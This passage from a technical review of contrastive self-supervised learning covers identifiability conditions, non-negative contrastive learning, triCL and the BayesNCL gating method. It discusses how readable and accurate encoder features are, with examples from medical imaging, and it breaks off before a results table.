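The rotation result of Zimmermann and colleagues requires much more variation within pairs than augmentation normally provides. *The Loss Is Not Enough* (Zaliaduonis, Putzky and colleagues, 2026) states this requirement as a diversity condition. For almost every $z$, a positive partner must have some chance of falling in every region of factor space that occurs in the data. Augmentation fails this condition by design, because cropping an image of a tumour should not turn it into an image of healthy tissue.

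Let $u$ be the factors that stay fixed between the two views and $v$ those that vary. Zaliaduonis and colleagues prove that an encoder that recovers all factors up to a rotation no longer has the lowest possible loss, because the loss falls if the encoder shrinks $v$ slightly. Suppose $u$ is 0.6 in both views, while $v$ changes from (0.8, 0) to (0, 0.8). The similarity between the views is 0.36. If the encoder multiplies $v$ by 0.9 and rescales both vectors to length 1, the similarity rises to 0.41. This makes the embeddings slightly less evenly spread, which raises the loss, but for a small enough change the gain in similarity lowers the loss by more.

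They tested the prediction on points on a sphere, using five different functions to generate the observations. When the condition held, a general-purpose network recovered the factors with a linear R² of at least 0.99. When they kept one coordinate fixed within pairs, R² fell to between 0.05 and 0.25 for four of the functions and to 0.72 for the fifth. These drops show that the rotation guarantee no longer applied, but they don't measure how much information was lost, because a linear fit also fails when the encoder preserves the factors but distorts them nonlinearly.

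Drawing the negatives from points with the same fixed coordinate raised R² to between 0.60 and 0.65 for the four worst-affected functions. An encoder designed to invert the generating function reached at least 0.88, but nobody has such an encoder for X-rays. On the small photographs of CIFAR-10, the fullest set of augmentations gave the highest probe accuracy, and architecture mattered more when the augmentations were limited. The CIFAR-10 results fit the theory, but probe accuracy does not measure whether an encoder has recovered the factors.

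The block recovery theorem is therefore more relevant to a SimCLR encoder trained with crops and colour changes. A developer who claims that the embedding matches the true factors up to a rotation would have to explain how every factor, including the disease, varied within the training pairs.

### Giving each augmentation its own part of the embedding

An encoder that discards colour is a poor choice for any later task that needs colour. Eastwood, von Kügelgen and colleagues (2023), in *Self-Supervised Disentanglement by Leveraging Structure in Data Augmentations*, instead try to store each kind of style separately. With colour distortion and rotation as the augmentations, the encoder feeds three projectors, and each projector has its own kind of training pair:

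| Colour setting in the two views | Rotation in the two views | What the projector should keep |
|---|---|---|
| Different | Different | Content |
| Same | Different | Colour |
| Different | Same | Rotation |

The loss pulls each pair together in the output of its own projector. The colour projector could satisfy this loss by encoding the content again, because its pairs also share content. An entropy term over all three outputs discourages this duplication, and a second entropy term on the content output stops the content from spreading into the other two.

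Eastwood and colleagues prove that if each style factor has one dimension, this approach recovers every one separately, up to an invertible change of scale, but still recovers content only as a block. The proof also requires content and style to be independent after augmentation. If one hospital sends mostly cancers, its stain colour is linked to the diagnosis. A small random shift of the original colour preserves that link, while replacing the colour with an entirely random one would break it. Eastwood and colleagues acknowledge that partial changes to dependent style factors are arguably the most realistic case, and that recovering the factors separately then seems infeasible.

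Their experiments also show how much style information remains in embeddings after ordinary training. On images of coloured shapes, SimCLR embeddings predicted style with an R² of 0.75 after weak augmentation and 0.38 after strong augmentation. Increasing the weight on agreement between partners until their embeddings nearly matched reduced the R² to 0.08 or less, without affecting content. In simulations, embeddings with more dimensions than content factors encoded style in the extra dimensions, and the same adjustment prevented this.

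Nobody knows how many content factors an X-ray contains. Shrestha and Fu (2024) prove in *Content-Style Learning from Unaligned Domains* that a sparsity constraint can remove the need to know this number, but their method trains an image generator on unpaired data and is not contrastive.

On ImageNet, Eastwood and colleagues used one projector for content, one for cropping and flipping, and one for changes in colour and sharpness. Across 13 other tasks, these projectors' output supported better predictions than a standard projector's output. For the encoder's own output, fine-tuning with the new loss improved performance only marginally, and training from scratch reduced it. The encoder's output still scored about 20 percentage points higher than the projectors' output. A hospital that wanted the separated factors would have to keep the projectors, which developers normally remove, and would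 probably lose accuracy.

Smith separates factors by varying the strength of the augmentations. Every training image gets its own strengths, which the developer records. Suppose the augmentation shifts a shape horizontally with variance $e^s$ and vertically with variance $e^{2s}$. At $s = 0$, both variances are 1, and the sum and difference of the two positions are uncorrelated, as are the positions themselves. At $s = 1$, the variances are 2.7 and 7.4, and the sum and difference have a correlation of −0.46. An encoder whose dimensions must stay uncorrelated at every strength therefore cannot use the sum and difference as its dimensions.

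This raised the MCC for three factors from 0.84 to 0.93 on images of simple shapes, while the information in the whole embedding changed little. With the largest variation in strength, the MCC fell to 0.58. Smith did not test natural images. The method also needs an augmentation that targets each factor. Developers can easily shift or enlarge a shape, but they have no comparable way to change a tumour's grade.

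### Disentanglement without negatives

Methods such as Barlow Twins, BYOL and SimSiam train on positive pairs alone. *An Empirical Study on Disentanglement of Negative-free Contrastive Learning* (2022) compares them with MoCo, which uses negatives. The study measures how much information each of an encoder's 1,000 dimensions carries about each known factor. Its score, MED, has a maximum of 100 and is high when each informative dimension follows a single factor. The study also calculates the score using only the two or three best-separated dimensions for each factor.

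| Method | Simple shapes, all dimensions | Simple shapes, selected | Faces, all dimensions | Faces, selected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MoCo | 4.2 | 16.1 | 5.8 | 7.9 |
| Barlow Twins | 6.0 | 21.7 | 4.2 | 5.7 |
| SimSiam | 26.5 | 39.1 | 5.3 | 7.2 |
| BYOL | 31.3 | 53.7 | 4.8 | 6.8 |

BYOL and SimSiam separated the factors of simple shapes much better than MoCo, but this advantage disappeared on photographs of faces. Barlow Twins scored little better than MoCo on the shapes, although its loss penalises correlated dimensions. The selected dimensions look better partly because the same measure was used to choose and evaluate them. Choosing them also requires labels for the factors.

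There is no theoretical reason to expect removing negatives to make dimensions readable. *Understanding Self-Supervised Learning via Latent Distribution Matching* (2026) extends identifiability results to methods without negatives, but in the spherical case the factors are still determined only up to an affine transformation, which can mix them. *DSReg* describes a similar limit for LeJEPA, which also uses no negatives. LeJEPA's guarantee for normally distributed factors leaves a rotation undetermined.

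### What to record and check

Before training, a developer can list the factors that matter and compare what the pairs do to them with what the later task needs. For tissue slides, part of the list might look like this:

| Factor | Changes within pairs? | Should the embedding keep it? | Test after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Laboratory's stain shade | Yes, through colour distortion | No | Predict the laboratory on data balanced for diagnosis |
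| Darkness of nuclei relative to surroundings | Yes, if contrast varies | Yes | Predict a pathologist's rating |
| Arrangement of glands | Yes, if crops are small | Yes | Predict the gland pattern |
| Pen marks | No | No | Add marks and measure how far the embedding moves |
| Tumour type | No | Yes | Predict the type at hospitals absent from training |

The pairs in this example work against the developer's aims for nuclei, glands and pen marks. A narrower contrast range and larger crops would help with nuclei and glands. The developer could address pen marks by drawing them on only one view in a pair.

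The record should include the range and probability of each alteration, because "colour distortion" could mean a barely visible shift or the loss of all colour. If the pairs come from captions or repeated scans, it should include who produced them and what they usually leave out. It should also list the weight given to agreement between the members of a pair.

The tests should use both a linear and a nonlinear probe. If only the linear probe fails, the representation still encodes the factor, but nonlinearly. Training a second encoder without the suspected alteration shows whether it caused the loss. This takes a lot of compute for a large encoder, but a smaller one trained on the same pairs can give an early indication of the loss.

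A claim that each dimension follows one factor needs a further test. The developer can vary one factor at a time, for example by rescanning the same slide on another scanner, and count how many dimensions change.

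## Training an encoder with non-negative features

Even with well-chosen training pairs, a single dimension can mix several factors, because the theorems for InfoNCE guarantee recovery of the factors only up to a rotation or as a single block. Non-negative contrastive learning (NCL) removes most of this ambiguity by replacing every negative value in the output vector with zero. Wang and colleagues otherwise keep SimCLR's pairs, networks and loss. They adapted the idea from an older method for finding interpretable components in tables of numbers.

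### Non-negative matrix factorization

Non-negative matrix factorization (NMF) approximates a table $V$ by the product $WH$ of two smaller matrices with no negative entries. In 1999, Daniel Lee and Sebastian Seung applied it to photographs of faces, and each component covered one region of the face. Non-negative components can only add up, so each tends to be a piece of the face. Principal component analysis produced components with no clear meaning. It allows negative values, so one component can add brightness that another removes, and neither has to resemble anything in the picture.

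Contrastive learning with the spectral loss of HaoChen and colleagues also factorizes a table. The entries of their matrix $\bar{A}$ are rescaled probabilities that two views form a positive pair. Since probabilities are never negative, NMF can be applied to this matrix too:

$$\min_{F_+ \geq 0} \|\bar{A} - F_+F_+^\top\|^2$$

The matrix has a row for every possible view, so no ordinary NMF program could process it. Wang and colleagues expand the square into the same three terms as in the unconstrained case. Apart from a constant, the result is

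$$\mathcal{L}_{NCL} = -2\,\mathbb{E}\left[f_+(x)^\top f_+(x^+)\right] + \mathbb{E}\left[\left(f_+(x)^\top f_+(x^-)\right)^2\right], \qquad f_+(x) \geq 0$$

The training objective is the spectral loss with the encoder's outputs constrained to be non-negative. An encoder that minimises this loss solves the NMF problem using only sampled pairs.

NCL factorizes a table of which views belong together, so its components are groups of views, unlike the image regions Lee and Seung found by factorizing the pixels of face images. A dimension might stand for photographs of deer, but the method has no particular tendency to find parts such as antlers.

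### Adding a ReLU and keeping dimensions alive

In code, the change takes one line. If $f$ is the usual output, NCL uses

$$f_+(x) = \text{ReLU}(f(x)) = \max(f(x), 0)$$

for each dimension. Other functions, such as the sigmoid, also give non-negative values, but they are never exactly zero, so every dimension would stay active. Wang and colleagues also use the ReLU with InfoNCE, for which the equivalence with NMF is not exact.

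ReLU can leave some dimensions permanently unused. It outputs zero for every negative input, so its gradient there is also zero. A dimension whose input is negative on every image therefore gets no training signal and may never become active. In one NCL encoder, 86 of 512 dimensions were dead in this way.

Wang and colleagues therefore tried keeping ReLU's output but calculating the gradient, which determines how training adjusts the weights, as if the function were GELU, a smooth curve close to ReLU. At an input of −0.5, ReLU has a gradient of 0 and GELU has one of 0.13, so training can still move the dimension. This does not help far below zero, because GELU's gradient changes sign at about −0.75 and so pushes an input of −2 the wrong way.

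The trick made the features more diverse on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 but worked less well than plain ReLU on ImageNet-100. In *Rectified LpJEPA*, Kuang, Dagade and colleagues (2026) compared the two versions while testing their own method for training sparse encoders, and found that linear probe accuracy differed by less than half a percentage point on ImageNet-100 and CIFAR-100. A developer can reasonably start with plain ReLU and count the dead dimensions.

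### Why the sign constraint blocks most rotations

For the encoder that gives cats the vector (1, 0) and cars the vector (0, 1), a 45-degree rotation turns the car vector into (−0.71, 0.71). NCL does not allow this because the first coordinate is negative. Every other rotation that changes the vectors also makes at least one coordinate negative. Swapping the two dimensions is allowed, but it does not mix them.

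The non-negativity constraint also makes the vectors sparse. Ordinary embeddings can be dissimilar while sharing all their active dimensions. For example, (0.6, 0.8) and (0.8, −0.6) have a dot product of 0.48 − 0.48 = 0. Without negative values, nothing can cancel, so two vectors have a dot product of zero only if they share no active dimensions. Training lowers the dot products of negative pairs, which pushes different images onto different dimensions and leaves about 90% of an NCL embedding's values at zero.

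Wang and colleagues compared non-negative contrastive learning (NCL) with a more familiar way to encourage sparsity, a penalty on the sum of the absolute values. With the spectral loss on CIFAR-10, NCL set 69.7% of values to zero and the penalty only 0.03%. The comparison favours NCL somewhat, because only values below 0.00001 counted as zero, and a penalty can make many values small without reaching that threshold. However, the penalty lowered linear probe accuracy from 88.0% to 87.2%, while NCL raised it to 88.6%.

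### What each dimension should contain

The theory assumes that every view belongs to one of $m$ hidden groups, called latent classes, though which one may be uncertain. Latent classes can be finer than the labels in a dataset, such as breeds within the label "dog". To draw a positive pair, one picks a latent class and then picks two views from it independently.

Under this assumption, Wang and colleagues prove that the following encoder minimises the NCL loss if it has one dimension per latent class:

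$$\phi_c(x) = \frac{P(c \mid x)}{\sqrt{P(c)}}$$

Here $P(c \mid x)$ is the posterior probability that view $x$ belongs to class $c$, and $P(c)$ is the prior, the overall frequency of the class.

Suppose there are two latent classes with priors of 0.25 and 0.75, and an image belongs to them with probabilities 0.9 and 0.1. Its embedding is

$$\left(\frac{0.9}{\sqrt{0.25}},\ \frac{0.1}{\sqrt{0.75}}\right) = (1.80,\ 0.12)$$

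A second image with probabilities 0.1 and 0.9 has the embedding (0.20, 1.04). The dot product of the two embeddings is 1.80 × 0.20 + 0.12 × 1.04, or about 0.48, which means the two images form a positive pair 0.48 times as often as they would if pairs were drawn at random. For two images with the same probabilities as the first, the figure is 3.25.

The proof rests on this relationship. If positive partners are independent within their latent class, Bayes' rule gives

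$$\frac{P(x,x')}{P(x)P(x')} = \sum_c \frac{P(c \mid x)\,P(c \mid x')}{P(c)} = \phi(x)^\top \phi(x')$$

The dot products therefore reproduce every entry of $\bar{A}$ exactly, and no encoder can do better than zero error.

Dividing by the square root of the prior gives rare classes larger values, so the values are not probabilities. An image that certainly belongs to a class gets a value of 2 if the prior is 0.25 but 10 if the prior is 0.01. The average of dimension $c$ over the dataset is $\sqrt{P(c)}$, so a developer could in principle recover the probability by multiplying a value by its dimension's average. In the example, 1.80 × 0.5 = 0.9. This works only for the spectral loss. The SimCLR version of NCL uses cosine similarity, which ignores vector length and so loses part of this scale.

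A linear classifier on the ideal embedding would also be readable. If every latent class lies within a single label, the best classifier for each label gives weight $\sqrt{P(c)}$ to each latent class in that label and zero to the rest. Its score for "dog" is the total probability of all the breeds, and a reviewer could check whether any class that isn't a dog has a nonzero weight.

### When the solution is unique

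A readable solution is of little use if training could just as easily find an unreadable one with the same loss. To rule this out, Wang and colleagues also assume that every latent class has at least one unambiguous example, a view that belongs to that class with probability 1.

Any other solution with as many dimensions must be the ideal embedding multiplied by an orthogonal matrix $T$. An unambiguous example has only one active dimension, so multiplying its embedding by $T$ gives a rescaled row of $T$, which NCL requires to be non-negative. Every class has such an example, so every row of $T$ is non-negative. The rows of an orthogonal matrix are also at right angles to each other, and non-negative rows can only be at right angles if no two are nonzero in the same position. Each row therefore has a single 1, and $T$ only reorders the dimensions.

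The earlier example, in which one pair in ten joins a cat to a car, has no unambiguous images. The readable solution was (0.95, 0.05) for the cat and (0.05, 0.95) for the car. Rotating both vectors together by up to about 3 degrees in either direction keeps every value non-negative and leaves the loss unchanged. At one extreme, the cat becomes (0.95, 0) and the car (0.11, 0.94). A reviewer would still interpret the dimensions the same way, so this small violation of the condition does little harm here. More ambiguous images would allow larger rotations.

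The encoder also cannot reach the ideal solution if it has fewer dimensions than there are latent classes. If it has more, Wang and colleagues let the spare dimensions be zero, but the loss also allows duplicates. A class with the value 1.80 in one dimension could instead have 1.27 in each of two, and all the dot products would stay the same if every image's value were split this way. Deleting one of the two dimensions would then leave the concept in the other, so a reviewer needs to look for duplicates even in an NCL encoder.

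### Do real images meet these conditions?

Two crops of one photograph share their lighting, camera and background, so they are not independent draws from a class such as "dog". Wang and colleagues reply that latent classes can be much finer than labels. In the extreme case, each original photograph is its own latent class, and its crops are independent by construction. But CIFAR-10 has 50,000 training photographs, and their projector for it had only 256 output dimensions. Making the classes fine enough for independence can therefore leave too few dimensions to meet the method's requirement. A class of one photograph also isn't a useful concept to inspect.

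Wang and colleagues checked the condition about unambiguous examples by counting the active dimensions of each CIFAR-10 image. About 70% of images had fewer than 20, but none had only one, and 16 had two. They attribute this to imperfect training and consider the condition approximately true. The count does not show whether every latent class has a nearly unambiguous example, since those 16 images could all belong to the same few classes.

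"Non-negative Contrastive Learning" also reports a test in which the independence assumption holds much better. The test used the ten CIFAR-10 labels as the latent classes and formed each positive pair from two random images with the same label. As the theory predicts, nearly all the activity of the NCL embedding was in about ten dimensions, while the activity of a standard encoder's embedding was spread over many. This is good evidence for the mechanism, but the test required labels, which contrastive learning is meant to avoid.

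For medical images, the theory's most doubtful assumption is that latent classes are mutually exclusive. The class probabilities for each image add up to 1, so a chest X-ray showing a tube and pneumonia cannot fully belong to both a "tube" class and a "pneumonia" class. It has to be split between them or belong to a separate class for the combination. Splitting makes both findings look weaker, and separate classes for combinations quickly use up the available dimensions.

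Kuang and colleagues compared the nearest neighbours that different encoders found for a photograph of a cat lying on a laptop. A SimCLR encoder found both cats and laptops, an NCL encoder found mostly cats, and the sparsest version of their own method found almost all laptops. When they cropped the photograph to show only the cat, this last encoder returned cats, so it could represent a cat but had favoured the laptop in the full scene. This is one photograph, but a hospital could run the same check on scans that contain both a device and a disease.

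### An earlier method that orders the dimensions

A unique solution does not have to be readable, as an earlier method from the same research group illustrates. Zhang, Wang and Wang (2023), in *Identifiable Contrastive Learning with Automatic Feature Importance Discovery*, introduced tri-factor contrastive learning, or triCL. It replaces the dot product in the loss with

$$f(x)^\top S f(x') = \sum_j s_j\, f_j(x)\, f_j(x')$$

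where training also learns the non-negative weights $s_j$. A penalty pushes the dimensions to be uncorrelated and to have the same average squared value. After training, the developer sorts the dimensions by weight.

Rotating the embedding would usually change this similarity, because the dimensions have different weights. Zhang and colleagues prove that with the spectral loss, each dimension is fixed apart from its sign if the $k$ largest singular values of $\bar{A}$ all differ. A developer can fix the sign by choosing a reference image for each dimension. *Low-Interaction-Rank Learning* (2026) similarly proposes fixing the axes by whitening, which standardises and decorrelates the embedding.

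The axes triCL selects are the eigenvectors of $\bar{A}$. In the cat and car example, the cat gets (1, −1) and the car gets (1, 1), and the two dimensions have weights of 1 and 0.8. The first dimension has the greater weight but is the same for both objects, so it doesn't distinguish them. In the theory, this happens on every dataset, because the leading eigenvector always gives a constant dimension. NCL would give nearly (1, 0) and (0, 1) after rescaling, which is much easier to read.

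The ordering is still useful for shortening an embedding. On ImageNet-100, the 50 highest-weighted triCL dimensions retrieved images of the same class about as well as the full embedding. The images with the highest values along the top ten dimensions were also visibly more alike than those along the bottom ten. Probe accuracy stayed close to that of standard training. With SimCLR, it went from 73.5% to 74.1% on ImageNet-100 and from 60.2% to 59.8% on CIFAR-100.

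To check uniqueness, Zhang and colleagues factorized a random matrix ten times and got identical triCL solutions, while the standard solutions differed. They used an exact algebraic method, so the check confirms the mathematics but does not show that two trained networks would learn matching features. A developer could test this for either method by training two encoders from different random starting points and counting the dimensions that closely match.

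### Results on ImageNet-100

Wang and colleagues trained SimCLR with and without the constraint, using a small ResNet-18 network. SEPIN@k, the average separate information in the top $k$ dimensions, shows the largest difference. The table gives it multiplied by 100:

| Dimensions included | Standard | NCL |
|---|---|---|
| Top 1 | 0.88 | 7.43 |
| Top 10 | 0.79 | 5.93 |
| Top 100 | 0.69 | 3.87 |
| All | 0.47 | 0.48 |

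The average over all dimensions barely changes, so NCL mainly concentrates this information in fewer dimensions. If the average in the last row includes all 2,048 dimensions, the top 100 hold about 39% of the total for NCL and 7% for standard training. The other 1,948 dimensions then average about 0.31 for NCL, compared with 0.46 for standard training. The claim that NCL "improves disentanglement" on ImageNet-100 is therefore true of the leading dimensions but not of a typical one.

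This concentration makes it possible to discard most of the embedding. Wang and colleagues ranked the dimensions by expected activation, the average value after scaling each embedding to length 1, and kept the top 512. They measured linear probe accuracy and image retrieval, which scores how well the ten most similar images match the class of a query image:

| Dimensions kept | Probe, standard | Probe, NCL | Retrieval, standard | Retrieval, NCL |
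|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 2,048 | 66.8 | 68.9 | 10.9 | 14.2 |
| Random 512 | 66.2 | 64.3 | 10.0 | 8.2 |
| Most active 512 | 66.5 | 68.9 | 10.2 | 14.2 |

Keeping only the most active quarter of the NCL dimensions did not reduce performance on either task. Keeping a random quarter reduced probe accuracy by 4.6 points, compared with 0.6 for the standard encoder. The larger drop is encouraging for anyone who wants to remove a concept by deleting dimensions, because it means the remaining dimensions cannot fully replace the deleted ones.

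A reviewer would also have only 512 dimensions to examine. But the ranking favours common features, so a shortcut that appears on a few scans, such as an unusual printed label, would rank low. The developer should therefore remove the low-ranked dimensions from the classifier's input as well as from the review.

On dSprites, a set of simple synthetic shapes with known factors, the benefit was small. Wang and colleagues measured it with the mutual information gap, which is high when one dimension carries much more information about a factor than the next best dimension does. NCL raised the gap from 0.037 to 0.065 out of a maximum of 1, so the factors remained almost entirely mixed. The researchers suggest that SimCLR's usual image alterations may be unsuitable for these shapes.

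The constraint had little effect on accuracy. Linear probe accuracy rose from 68.7% to 69.4% on ImageNet-100, from 58.6% to 59.7% on CIFAR-100 and from 87.6% to 87.8% on CIFAR-10. The largest gain in these tests was with fine-tuning on ImageNet-100, from 77.3% to 79.2%. On three test sets with other kinds of images of the same 100 classes, including sketches and corrupted photographs, accuracy rose by 0.9 to 1.6 points.

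Two independent groups have since repeated the comparison. Cui and colleagues also found a small gain on ImageNet-100, from 68.3% to 69.6%, and almost no change on CIFAR-10. Kuang and colleagues trained a larger network, ResNet-50, for 1,000 epochs, or passes through the data, and found a small loss, from 83.4% to 82.6%. They did only one run, so the difference could be due to chance. Together, the three studies suggest that a developer should expect about the same accuracy as with standard training.

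The replication by Cui and colleagues found the features less readable. Average semantic consistency was 53.8% on CIFAR-10, 9.9% on CIFAR-100 and 14.9% on ImageNet-100. With a ResNet-50 on ImageNet-100, it was 6.4%. These scores are well above those of always-active dimensions, but they would be close to 100% if each dimension followed a latent class within one label, as the theory of the readable classifier assumes. Weak activity lowers the scores. Dimensions for shared backgrounds also lower them, and Bayesian gating tries to switch these dimensions off.

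### The readable features are in the projector's output

Wang and colleagues apply the ReLU to the output of the projector, which developers normally remove after training. The example images and the results for consistency, sparsity, SEPIN scores and the selection of 512 dimensions all come from this output. The small gains in accuracy with all features come from the encoder's output, the vector that a hospital's classifier would usually receive. The results therefore do not show that a single vector is both readable and as accurate as the usual one.

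A ResNet encoder's output is already non-negative, but this does not give its dimensions the interpretability that NCL is designed to produce. The loss compares vectors only after the projector combines the encoder's dimensions using positive and negative weights, so two dissimilar images can still share active encoder dimensions.

Kuang and colleagues measured both outputs, which gives an estimate of how much accuracy is lost by using the readable one. The table gives linear probe accuracy in percent. The last row averages six other datasets, including photographs of textures, flowers, food and pets, with encoders trained on ImageNet-100.

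| Test | SimCLR encoder | NCL encoder | SimCLR projector | NCL projector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet-100, ResNet-50 | 83.4 | 82.6 | 77.9 | 76.9 |
| ImageNet-100, vision transformer | 74.2 | 74.5 | 66.9 | 63.8 |
| CIFAR-100 | 66.0 | 66.2 | 62.0 | 61.9 |
| Six other datasets | 70.1 | 72.8 | 48.3 | 33.2 |

Switching from the NCL encoder's output to the projector's lowers performance by 4 to 11 points on the images used for training, and by almost 40 points on other datasets. On those other datasets, the NCL projector is also 15 points worse than SimCLR's, even though the NCL encoder is slightly better. A hospital that uses an encoder trained on other images would likewise be applying it to data it wasn't trained on.

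The non-negative constraint alone probably doesn't explain the 15-point gap. Kuang and colleagues also applied it to VICReg, a method related to Barlow Twins that uses no negatives, and the projector's average on the six datasets stayed at 31.8%. NCL's extreme sparsity is a more likely cause. With the ResNet-50, only 0.85% of its values were active, or about 17 of 2,048 dimensions per image.

Their own method, which also produces non-negative vectors, lets the developer set a target for sparsity. In one series of encoders, the projector's average fell from 45.4% with a target of about 16% active values to 28.6% with about 2% and 14.1% with about 0.1%. A developer who needs readable features for several tasks may therefore want to allow more active dimensions than NCL produces by itself.

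Removing the projector can also hide a shortcut from a reviewer. *Investigating the Benefits of Projection Head for Representation Learning* (2024) shows theoretically that earlier layers can learn features that are absent from later ones. *Improving Domain Generalization in Contrastive Learning using Adaptive Temperature Control* (2026) reports that, for handwritten digits whose colours depended on their source, a classifier could identify the source more easily from the encoder's output as the projector got larger. The paper hypothesizes that the projector learns to ignore the source so that the encoder doesn't have to, but cautions that the finding may not hold for real images.

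If it does hold for tissue slides, a reviewer could examine every dimension of the projector's output, find none that responds to the hospital, and approve the encoder even though the hospital is easy to identify from the encoder's output. *Projection Head is Secretly an Information Bottleneck* (2025) notes that theoretical work, too, has often analysed the projector's output, although users take the encoder's.

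The most direct solution is to keep the projector, train the medical classifier on its non-negative output, and accept the loss of accuracy. If the classifier uses the encoder's output instead, the reviewer has to test that output separately.

Another option is to train without a projector. Wang and colleagues tried this in supervised learning, making both the features and the classifier's weights non-negative. Each class score is then a sum of non-negative contributions from the constrained features. On ImageNet-100, accuracy rose from 76.1% to 78.6%. This experiment used labels from the start, so it does not show that self-supervised training would work as well without a projector.

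### Uses since 2025

Researchers have also adopted the constraint for models where the gap between the two outputs is smaller or absent. CLIP has only a linear map after each encoder, and users keep this map, so a ReLU after it acts on the vector they receive. Wang and colleagues extended the theory to image-text pairs, where the rows of the table $\bar{A}$ are images and the columns are texts. Qin and colleagues use this theory to justify adding a ReLU to CLIP during training. They report that non-negativity alone is not enough to learn a satisfactory set of features, and they also greatly increase the number of dimensions.

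*Beyond Matryoshka* (2025) applies a non-negative contrastive loss to sparse autoencoders. It reports fewer dead dimensions than with ordinary sparse autoencoders, and cites the uniqueness theorem as a guarantee that the features are identifiable. That guarantee seems weaker than the paper suggests, because in the loss as printed, each vector is its own positive partner, so every input is effectively a separate latent class. The theorem would then require as many dimensions as there are inputs.

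Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) provide the NCL code, trained encoders and training logs in *non neg* for developers who want to test these claims on their own images. The scripts calculate consistency and sparsity, and a useful first experiment would be to run them on the projector and encoder outputs of the same network.

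## Gating out features shared by many classes

NCL fixes the axes of an embedding, but a dimension can still respond to something many classes share. Cui and colleagues trained an NCL encoder on ImageNet-100, and one of its least class-specific dimensions responded to blue water, sky and snow. Another responded to human faces and bodies, which often appear in photographs of musical instruments and tools. Cui and colleagues attribute such dimensions to a conflict in the contrastive loss. Their method, BayesNCL, presented at ICML in 2026, adds a gate that can switch off any dimension for any image.

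### A bird and a plane under the same sky

Suppose one dimension of an NCL encoder responds to blue sky. Two crops of a bird photograph both show sky, so high values on this dimension make the positive pair more similar. They also make the bird more similar to a negative, a photograph of a plane under the same sky. Training therefore pushes the bird's sky value up to bring the positive pair together and down to separate the bird from the plane.

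The gradient of InfoNCE gives the net effect. Let $z_k$ be the bird's value on dimension $k$, $z_k^+$ its partner's value and $z_{j,k}^-$ the value for negative $j$. If the loss assigns probability $p_0$ to the true partner and $p_j$ to negative $j$, then for dot-product similarities

$$\frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial z_k} = \frac{1}{\tau}\left(\sum_j p_j\, z_{j,k}^- - (1-p_0)\, z_k^+\right)$$

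Training raises $z_k$ when the gradient is negative and lowers it when the gradient is positive. Suppose the temperature is 0.2, the partner's sky value is 0.5 and $p_0$ is 0.9, which leaves 0.1 for the negatives. If no negative shows any sky, the gradient is −0.25 and the bird's sky value rises. If all the negatives are planes with a sky value of 0.8, the gradient is 0.15 and the bird's sky value falls.

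Cui and colleagues argue that shared dimensions swing back and forth in this way, with a gradient that averages near zero but has high variance, and so never acquire a clear meaning. They state this as a proposition but don't prove it. The formula suggests that it doesn't always hold, because if every image had the same sky value, the two terms would cancel exactly in every batch and nothing would swing. The conflict should be greatest for features that appear in many images but not all.

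InfoNCE may also suppress a background shared by all images without any gate. Robinson, Sun and colleagues (2021) prove in *Can contrastive learning avoid shortcut solutions?* that if a positive pair and all its negatives share a feature, any encoder that minimises the loss ignores that feature. The proof assumes unlimited negatives and evenly distributed features.

### The gradient evidence

To test their explanation, Cui and colleagues measured at ten checkpoints during training on CIFAR-100 how often each dimension was active, how consistent it was and how much its gradient varied. In NCL, dimensions that were active more often tended to have more variable gradients, with rank correlations between 0.64 and 0.82. Dimensions with more variable gradients tended to be less consistent, with correlations between −0.52 and −0.71. With the gate, both relationships were weaker at most checkpoints.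 At the last checkpoint, after 100 epochs, the gate reduced the first correlation from 0.74 to 0.56 and weakened the second from −0.64 to −0.40.

A simpler explanation for the NCL correlations between gradients and consistency is activation frequency, which could produce them even if no conflict existed. ReLU passes no gradient when a dimension is inactive, so a rarely active dimension has zero gradient on most images and therefore low gradient variance. It also tends to have high consistency, because its few active images can cover only a few classes.

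The published correlations imply that the partial correlation between gradient variance and consistency in NCL, controlling for activation frequency, is between −0.08 and 0.16 at all ten checkpoints. Gradient variance therefore predicts little about a dimension's consistency once its activation frequency is known. The conflict may still exist, but this experiment is weak evidence that it makes dimensions hard to interpret.

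### Weighting features by how rare they are

A match on a rare feature tells more about whether two images belong together than a match on a common one. Cui and colleagues express this as a similarity that divides each dimension's contribution by its prevalence $\pi_k$, the overall frequency of the feature:

$$s(z, z') = \sum_k \frac{z_k z'_k}{\pi_k}$$

If half of all images show sky and 1% show a particular bird species, sky gets a weight of 2 and the species gets a weight of 100. A match on the species then counts 50 times as much as an equally strong match on sky.

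The formula comes from the same latent-class model as NCL. In the ideal encoder that Wang and colleagues derive, each class probability is divided by the square root of that class's prevalence, so the ordinary dot product already equals the weighted similarity. Cui and colleagues leave out this division because they treat NCL's values as plain probabilities. Reweighting could still help a real encoder, which may fall well short of the ideal, but the theory does not show that NCL's similarity is flawed.

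Each feature's prevalence is unknown during training, so BayesNCL approximates these weights with the gate instead of calculating them. The approximation is rough because the gate can remove a common feature but cannot multiply a rare one by 100.

### How the gate works

BayesNCL processes each image in five steps:

1. The network produces a non-negative vector $z$, as in NCL.
2. A small second network with two layers, the gating head, gives every dimension a probability $\alpha_k$ between 0 and 1.
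3. The program sets a mask $m_k$ to 1 if $\alpha_k$ is above 0.5 and to 0 otherwise.
4. It multiplies each $z_k$ by $m_k$, which leaves open dimensions unchanged and sets closed ones to zero.
5. It calculates InfoNCE on the masked vectors and adds a penalty on the gate probabilities.

A sky value of 0.6 with a gate probability of 0.7 stays at 0.6. With a gate probability of 0.4, it becomes 0.

Because of the threshold, a tiny change in $\alpha_k$ usually doesn't change the mask, so the true gradient is zero and the contrastive loss couldn't train the gating head. BayesNCL therefore uses a straight-through estimator, which calculates the loss with the mask of 0 or 1 but calculates the gradient as if the mask were $\alpha_k$. If a smaller sky value would reduce the loss, this gradient lowers the gate probability, and the gate may close.

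The penalty is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution is from another. It compares each gate with a fixed prior probability $\rho$ of being open:

$$D_k = \alpha_k \ln\frac{\alpha_k}{\rho} + (1-\alpha_k)\ln\frac{1-\alpha_k}{1-\rho}$$

The total loss includes these penalties, weighted by $\lambda = 0.00003$. Cui and colleagues set $\rho$ to 0.8 for the two CIFAR datasets and to 0.6 for ImageNet-100.

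They also block the gating head's gradient from reaching the encoder. They think the encoder would otherwise learn to lower the penalty by reducing its activity everywhere. Removing the block lowered consistency on ImageNet-100 from 36.1% to 22.3% and linear probe accuracy from 70.4% to 67.5%.

### How much more readable are the dimensions?

The main comparison used ResNet-18 encoders. The table gives average semantic consistency and linear probe accuracy, both in percent:

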